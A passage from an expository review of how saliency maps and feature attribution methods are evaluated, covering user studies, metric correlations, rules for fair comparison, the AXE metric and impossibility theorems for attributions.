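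In an earlier study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) also found mixed results. Maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some features the network responded to, but helped them very little to predict its output on new images.

### Do automatic scores predict usefulness?

Colin and colleagues compared their usefulness scores with deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. Insertion and μFidelity, another faithfulness metric, were no better at predicting which methods helped people. The researchers worry that pursuing faithfulness may even make maps less useful.

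That goes further than the data allow, because the comparison has only six methods in each scenario. It also depends on deletion being a good measure of faithfulness, but removal tests are biased. If a method scores well only because its scattered pixels disrupt the network, there is no reason to expect its maps to help people. The results are therefore evidence against using these metrics to predict usefulness, but not evidence against faithfulness itself.

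In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested scores that compare a map with a hand-drawn box. They asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier's label for an image was correct. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and most also saw a map or three similar training images. The maps came from Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high.

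For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between people's accuracy and the map's score was 0.22 for intersection over union, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of intersection over union. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, all correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even at the highest correlation, 0.22, the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy. Kim, Meister and colleagues found almost no correlation between such scores and workers' confidence in a prediction.

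Noise may explain some of the weakness of these correlations, since Nguyen and colleagues guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of image and map. The correlations also cover only images the classifier got right. But two studies with different tasks both found that a map's overlap with the object is a weak indicator of whether the map will help someone judge a prediction.

### What a task leaves open

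A map can be useful to people without being faithful to the classifier. In the husky scenario, a program that marked everything except the animal would have directed people to the background, so it might have done as well as Grad-CAM without using the classifier. Colin and colleagues' control does not rule this out, because a map of whatever catches the eye does not necessarily mark the background.

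Nguyen and colleagues included a stronger control, a separate network that highlights the most prominent object in any image. Their test images included ordinary photographs and ones altered to fool the classifier. These are the percentages of labels that people judged correctly:

| What people saw besides the classifier's confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
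| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, the differences between the three kinds of map were not significant. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each type occurs, people with any of the three maps beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 percentage points, while people who saw only its confidence beat it by 4. The object maps, which were made without the classifier, therefore helped people about as much as maps that explained it. The object maps may have helped partly because people who saw them tended to reject more labels, which is the right response when the classifier is wrong.

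In this task, people judge whether the prediction is correct, which doesn't test what the network used to make it. Highlighting a lorikeet can help a person recognise it whether or not the classifier relied on the bird. Having people predict the network's output comes closer to testing faithfulness, but they can still learn patterns in its outputs from the examples alone. In the leaves scenario, people without maps correctly predicted 78.6% of the outputs by the last round.

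*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested people on a question whose answer was approximately known. It trained networks on photographs with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong, so that some networks relied more on the caption and others on the picture. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and judged whether the caption or the picture mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Their answers alone cannot show whether this failure came from the maps or from the people reading them.

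## What would a fair comparison of methods require?

None of the metrics described so far is neutral, so a fair comparison has to make each metric's bias visible and stop people from choosing the bias that suits them. Eight rules would do most of this:

1. State the question before computing any maps, including the class, any rival class and the output to track. Otherwise a test may reject a map that is right about a different output.
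2. Give every method the same information about the class, the same layer, the same resolution and the same computing time. Much of Grad-CAM's lead on mosaics disappeared when other methods explained the same layer, and BEE tried eight maps per image while its rivals submitted one.
3. Disclose any objective or operation that a method shares with a metric, so that readers can discount results such as occlusion's perfect score on deletion rank correlation.
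4. Report every method under every replacement value, because anyone who reports only one can pick the winner. If two methods swap places, neither is better in general.
5. Include random noise, an edge detector and a single map reused for every class, to expose metrics that reward speckle, outlines or the most prominent object. Also include a map optimised for the metric, to show how high a score can go.
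6. Choose the main metric before seeing any results, and make sure nobody used it to develop or tune a method. This prevents people from picking a favourable metric afterwards or training for the test.
7. Compare methods image by image, report the size of each difference and correct for the number of comparisons, so that neither a trivial difference nor a lucky one passes for a finding.
8. Have someone other than the methods' inventors run the comparison, because inventors may tune their own method most carefully. The inventors should still approve the settings, since a poor set-up can make a sound method look bad.

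A fair comparison has to start with the choice of metric, because the metric can change the ranking. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) scored eight methods on ImageNet photographs. On the pointing game, SmoothGrad came third and layer-wise relevance propagation came last, but on ROAD they swapped places. A supporter of either method could therefore pick the metric that favors it and still publish accurate results. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024), which covers eight methods, six network designs and four datasets, also reports that rankings can diverge when the settings differ.

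The random and optimised maps give each metric a scale. If *m* is a method's score, its position between the two is:

$$q = \frac{m - m_{\text{random}}}{m_{\text{optimised}} - m_{\text{random}}}$$

On Zhou and Shah's film reviews, random maps scored 0.006 and beam search 0.720, so *q* is 0.90 for LIME, 0.65 for occlusion and 0.30 for the gradient. LIME therefore achieved 90% of beam search's improvement over random maps. The best-scoring map may itself be unfaithful, so this does not mean that LIME is 90% faithful.

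Comparing methods image by image helps because some photographs are harder than others for every method, and pairing removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. If no real differences exist, a study with 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Holm's correction reduces this chance to at most 5% by requiring the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on. Testing one network on even a thousand photographs provides evidence about that network only, so a claim about networks in general requires testing several.

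### Three methods and three questions

Suppose a vision transformer labels a photograph "husky", with "shih-tzu" second. The pointwise method is Grad-CAM applied to the husky logit, the contrastive method is Grad-CAM applied to the difference between the husky and shih-tzu logits, and the class-agnostic method is attention rollout. All three have the same resolution, one value per image patch, but Grad-CAM uses one layer while rollout multiplies attention matrices across all layers. So the tester should add gradient attention rollout, which covers the same layers as rollout but depends on the class.

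The earlier two-region image shows which output suits each method. The dog's body adds 4 to both logits, and its pale eyes add 1 to the husky logit only.

| Region removed | Fall in the husky logit | Fall in the gap between the logits | Total change in both logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Eyes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pointwise map should rank the body first, and a contrastive map should rank the eyes first. Rollout is neither kind of map, but we can fairly test whether it finds the patches that affect the outputs as a whole. Even this class-agnostic test must specify whether it measures changes in logits or probabilities. The body has the largest total effect on the logits, but removing it leaves both probabilities unchanged, so the eyes have the largest total effect on the probabilities.

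A rollout map that marks the body would get a perfect score for the husky logit even though it doesn't depend on the class. The tester therefore also needs photographs that contain two of the network's classes, such as a husky and a tabby cat, and should score the maps for both. If each animal supports only its own class, a single map that ranks the dog first gets the best possible score for "husky" and the worst possible score for "tabby cat", which average to the same score as a random order.

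Comparing Grad-CAM with rollout on the husky logit can show which method better explains "husky", but not whether gradients trace information better than attention does. To test that, one should compare rollout with gradient attention rollout averaged over the classes. Comparing the pointwise and contrastive maps on the gap can validly check whether the contrastive map works as intended, but it can't show that the pointwise map is bad.

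It would count against Grad-CAM if removing its top patches lowered the right logit no faster than removing rollout's on photographs with two animals, or if random noise did better. It would count against the contrastive method if removing its top patches closed the gap no faster than removing the pointwise map's. Rollout gives the same map for the dog and the cat, so it can't be used to answer "why a husky?", but that doesn't show that it traces information badly. It would be better evidence of that if an edge detector did better than rollout on a test of tracing information.

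### What existing frameworks supply

The *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library of metrics for explanations, already recommend parts of this protocol: including a random explanation as a control, investigating how the settings change the result, and never relying on a single metric. They also warn that the metrics' original authors have not verified the library's versions. Published definitions are sometimes incomplete and the original code is often unavailable, so two teams using a metric with the same name may be computing different things. A fair comparison should therefore include published code as well as the metrics' names.

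A faithful map of a bad model may be what an engineer needs to repair it, so one of the warnings goes too far. Quantus advises users to make sure that the model is well trained, because a badly behaved model will have useless explanations.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest guide to choosing metrics. It reviews 362 publications and sorts their metrics into 41 groups, each containing metrics that work in similar ways. It classifies each group by the quality it is meant to measure, the type of explanation and the context of the evaluation. The seven qualities include fidelity, plausibility and continuity, so the scheme separates faithfulness from what people find convincing. The groups could help a tester find a main metric that works differently from those used in development. The catalogue leaves out studies with people, and testers cannot use it to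 determine which question the user has.

Two benchmarks make broad comparisons. *M4* (2023) applies the same faithfulness metrics across images, text and several kinds of network, including ResNets and transformers. LATEC, from *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), covers 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics, and includes three-dimensional data as well as ordinary images. It was a response to gaps and inconsistencies in 18 earlier studies, many of which had tested only a few networks, datasets or metrics.

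This breadth can show whether a ranking holds for another network or another kind of data. It doesn't remove circularity, because LIME resembles M4's removal tests no matter how many models the benchmark includes.

### Scoring explanations without altering the input

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes AXE, a metric that needs neither a known correct explanation nor altered inputs. It starts from three principles. First, the explanation a metric prefers should be able to change with the input. Second, it should be able to change with the model. Third, the metric's score should not change if the model's behaviour changes only on unrealistic inputs. The third principle excludes ordinary removal tests.

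AXE is for tables of data and models with a yes-or-no output. For each record, it works as follows:

1. Take the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest, ignoring signs.
2. Find the *k* records in the dataset that are closest on those features alone.
3. Use the model's predictions for these neighbours to guess its prediction for the record.

The score is the share of records for which the guess is right. Suppose a dataset has four clusters centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model outputs "yes" whenever the first feature is positive. For a point near (2, 2), the model outputs "yes" for all the closest neighbours on the first feature, so an explanation that names this feature scores about 1. Its outputs for the closest neighbours on the second feature are split between "yes" and "no", so an explanation that names that feature scores about 0.5. A removal test that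 changes the features only slightly would give both explanations 0, because neither change would alter the prediction.

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to hide discrimination. On real records, these models base their predictions on a protected feature, such as race, but they are designed so that LIME or SHAP names a harmless one. The researchers wrote explanations that named either the protected feature or a decoy, and compared how each metric ranked them. AXE ranked the correct explanations higher in all ten set-ups. PGI, which disturbs the features ranked most important, failed to do so in three, and PGU, which disturbs those ranked least important, failed in seven. For one lending model, PGI scored the decoy explanation 0.148 and the correct one 0.032, while AXE scored them 0.680 and 1.000.

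This is good evidence that a model built to mislead an explainer can also mislead a metric that alters inputs in a similar way. The test was also easy for AXE, because a single feature decided the predictions, so inputs with similar values of that feature nearly always had the same prediction. A separate comparison used *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark of six explanation methods and eleven metrics. There, PGI and PGU ranked random explanations surprisingly high, which supports the rule about control maps.

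AXE avoids the assumption behind removal tests but makes another, that a feature matters if it helps predict the model's output across the dataset. Suppose a table lists each salary in both pounds and dollars, at a fixed exchange rate, and the model uses only the pounds. Each record has the same neighbours in either column, so AXE gives an explanation that names the dollars the same score as one that names the pounds. Telling the two apart would require changing one column without the other, which AXE's last principle rules out. AXE would also penalise an explanation that names the microphone that records only the fan, because that recording alone cannot predict the output, even though the model fails without it.

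Minor settings can also decide the result. For one diabetes prediction with five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4, so a single neighbour seems to separate each method from the next. The published procedure does not specify whether a record may count as its own neighbour. If it may, almost any feature would recover the prediction when *k* = 1.

AXE would be hard to use on photographs because the same pixel position can show an ear in one picture and sky in the next. Its main lesson for image research is that a metric can avoid one shared operation and still depend on an assumption that needs to be justified.

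### No explanation is accurate everywhere

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods each fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's behaviour around the input. The methods differ in which changes to the input they use and how they measure error. SmoothGrad adds random noise, integrated gradients scales the whole input between zero and its full value, and occlusion involves one feature at a time. The others are the gradient, gradient times input, LIME, a variant of LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, DeepLIFT and FullGrad do not fit the framework.

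Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of simple models and $\ell$ the error. The distance between the network *f* and its best simple approximation is:

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x)$$

By the theorem, however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least *d* in another. For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for *x* between −1 and 1, and let the simple models be straight lines. The best line is the constant 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5, so *d* = 0.5. The gradient at zero gives a flat line at 0, which is almost exact near zero but wrong by 1 at both ends.

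If the network is itself one of the simple models, *d* is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. The neighbourhood with the large error may also be one that nobody cares about. The theorem therefore does not show that all methods are equally good for a particular purpose. Once someone has fixed the neighbourhood and the error measure, the method that minimises that error is best by definition.

Han and colleagues confirmed this on a network that predicts life expectancy from data about countries. They changed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should affect the output little. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when it added noise. A user therefore has a reason to prefer one method if they know which changes matter, but should not expect a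 benchmark to provide that reason otherwise.

They also propose choosing methods that exactly recover the model when it is simple enough. For a linear model with continuous inputs, the gradient and SmoothGrad pass this test, while gradient times input fails. But the test assumes that the weights are the right explanation, and as with the two investments, a method that fails may only be measuring something different.

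### What some attributions cannot tell us

A stronger result applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the values it assigns to an input's features add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its average output for the reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, the value assigned to each feature depends only on that feature's function.

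Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature changes slightly. The user has two candidate answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", and sees only the attribution. Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the user recognises each answer when it is true, in the worst case over all possible models. The theorem states that:

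$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

For example, compare two models with one feature, $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 4\max(0,\, x - 0.5)$, at an input of 1 with a reference of 0. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so completeness requires the attribution to be 1 for both. But near the input, raising *x* raises *f* and lowers *g*. The attribution correctly gives the difference from the reference, but it doesn't show how the output changes near the input.

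The theorem applies to model classes rich enough to combine any local behaviour with different behaviour further away, as reasonably large neural networks can. It also requires the references to include values outside the neighbourhood of interest. It does not apply to linear models, or to methods such as the plain gradient, which answers the question correctly for sufficiently small changes. The theorem covers the worst case, so networks trained on real data may be easier to interpret.

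Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with ten networks each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some simple tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image result is weak evidence about coarse saliency maps, because the tests changed single pixels, which rarely matter much.

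They also state that for the curves $ax^n - x$, where *a* is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. The claim as printed needs a further condition, such as references that average zero. With $n = 2$ and a single reference of 0.87, the sign is wrong only about 1% of the time.

Whether an explanation is informative also depends on what one assumes about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any polynomial, because whatever labels one picks for a finite set of other points, some polynomial matches them and has that gradient. The gradient becomes informative when the possible models have smooth and bounded gradients. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scoring each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions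 if some features are correlated, and recommends scoring groups of features instead.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the task and querying the model directly. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing the values of ten watermark pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method cannot replace a map of a whole photograph, but it can check a specific suspicion that someone forms from a map.

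### Should the field stop to define its goals?

In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that research on explanations should put definitions, evaluation and use ahead of developing new methods. They had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on the subject from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classed 77% as proposing a new method and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness, but only 11% as formally defining a goal for explanations and 11% as including a user study.

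The smaller figures are uncertain. The researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of them, so the error rate could be as large as those figures. Errors of this size probably can't explain the gap between 77% and 11%.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. In choosing a method, 53% were guided by ease of use or good documentation, and 29% by rigorous research backing. Among the respondents, 44% had a problem knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or simply assumed it. Yet 76% said that the explanations had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that practitioners ignore existing metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work. Their survey figures are compatible with this claim, but people may also avoid metrics because they are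 hard to set up.

They consider the objection that theory often follows practice, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning could measure its progress by the accuracy of its predictions, while explanation research has no comparable measure. The reply is persuasive for saliency maps, where changing the replacement value can reverse a ranking. They do not call for a pause in developing methods, and they exempt research that studies the inside of networks for its own sake.

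Their checklist for new papers has five points: a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that matches the goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users. They also suggest treating every automatic metric as a hypothesis. Before relying on a deletion score, for example, researchers would check that better-scoring maps help people do a particular task better. The weak correlations found by Colin and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many current metrics would fail this check. Passing it would not establish faithfulness, because a map can help people without depending on the classifier.
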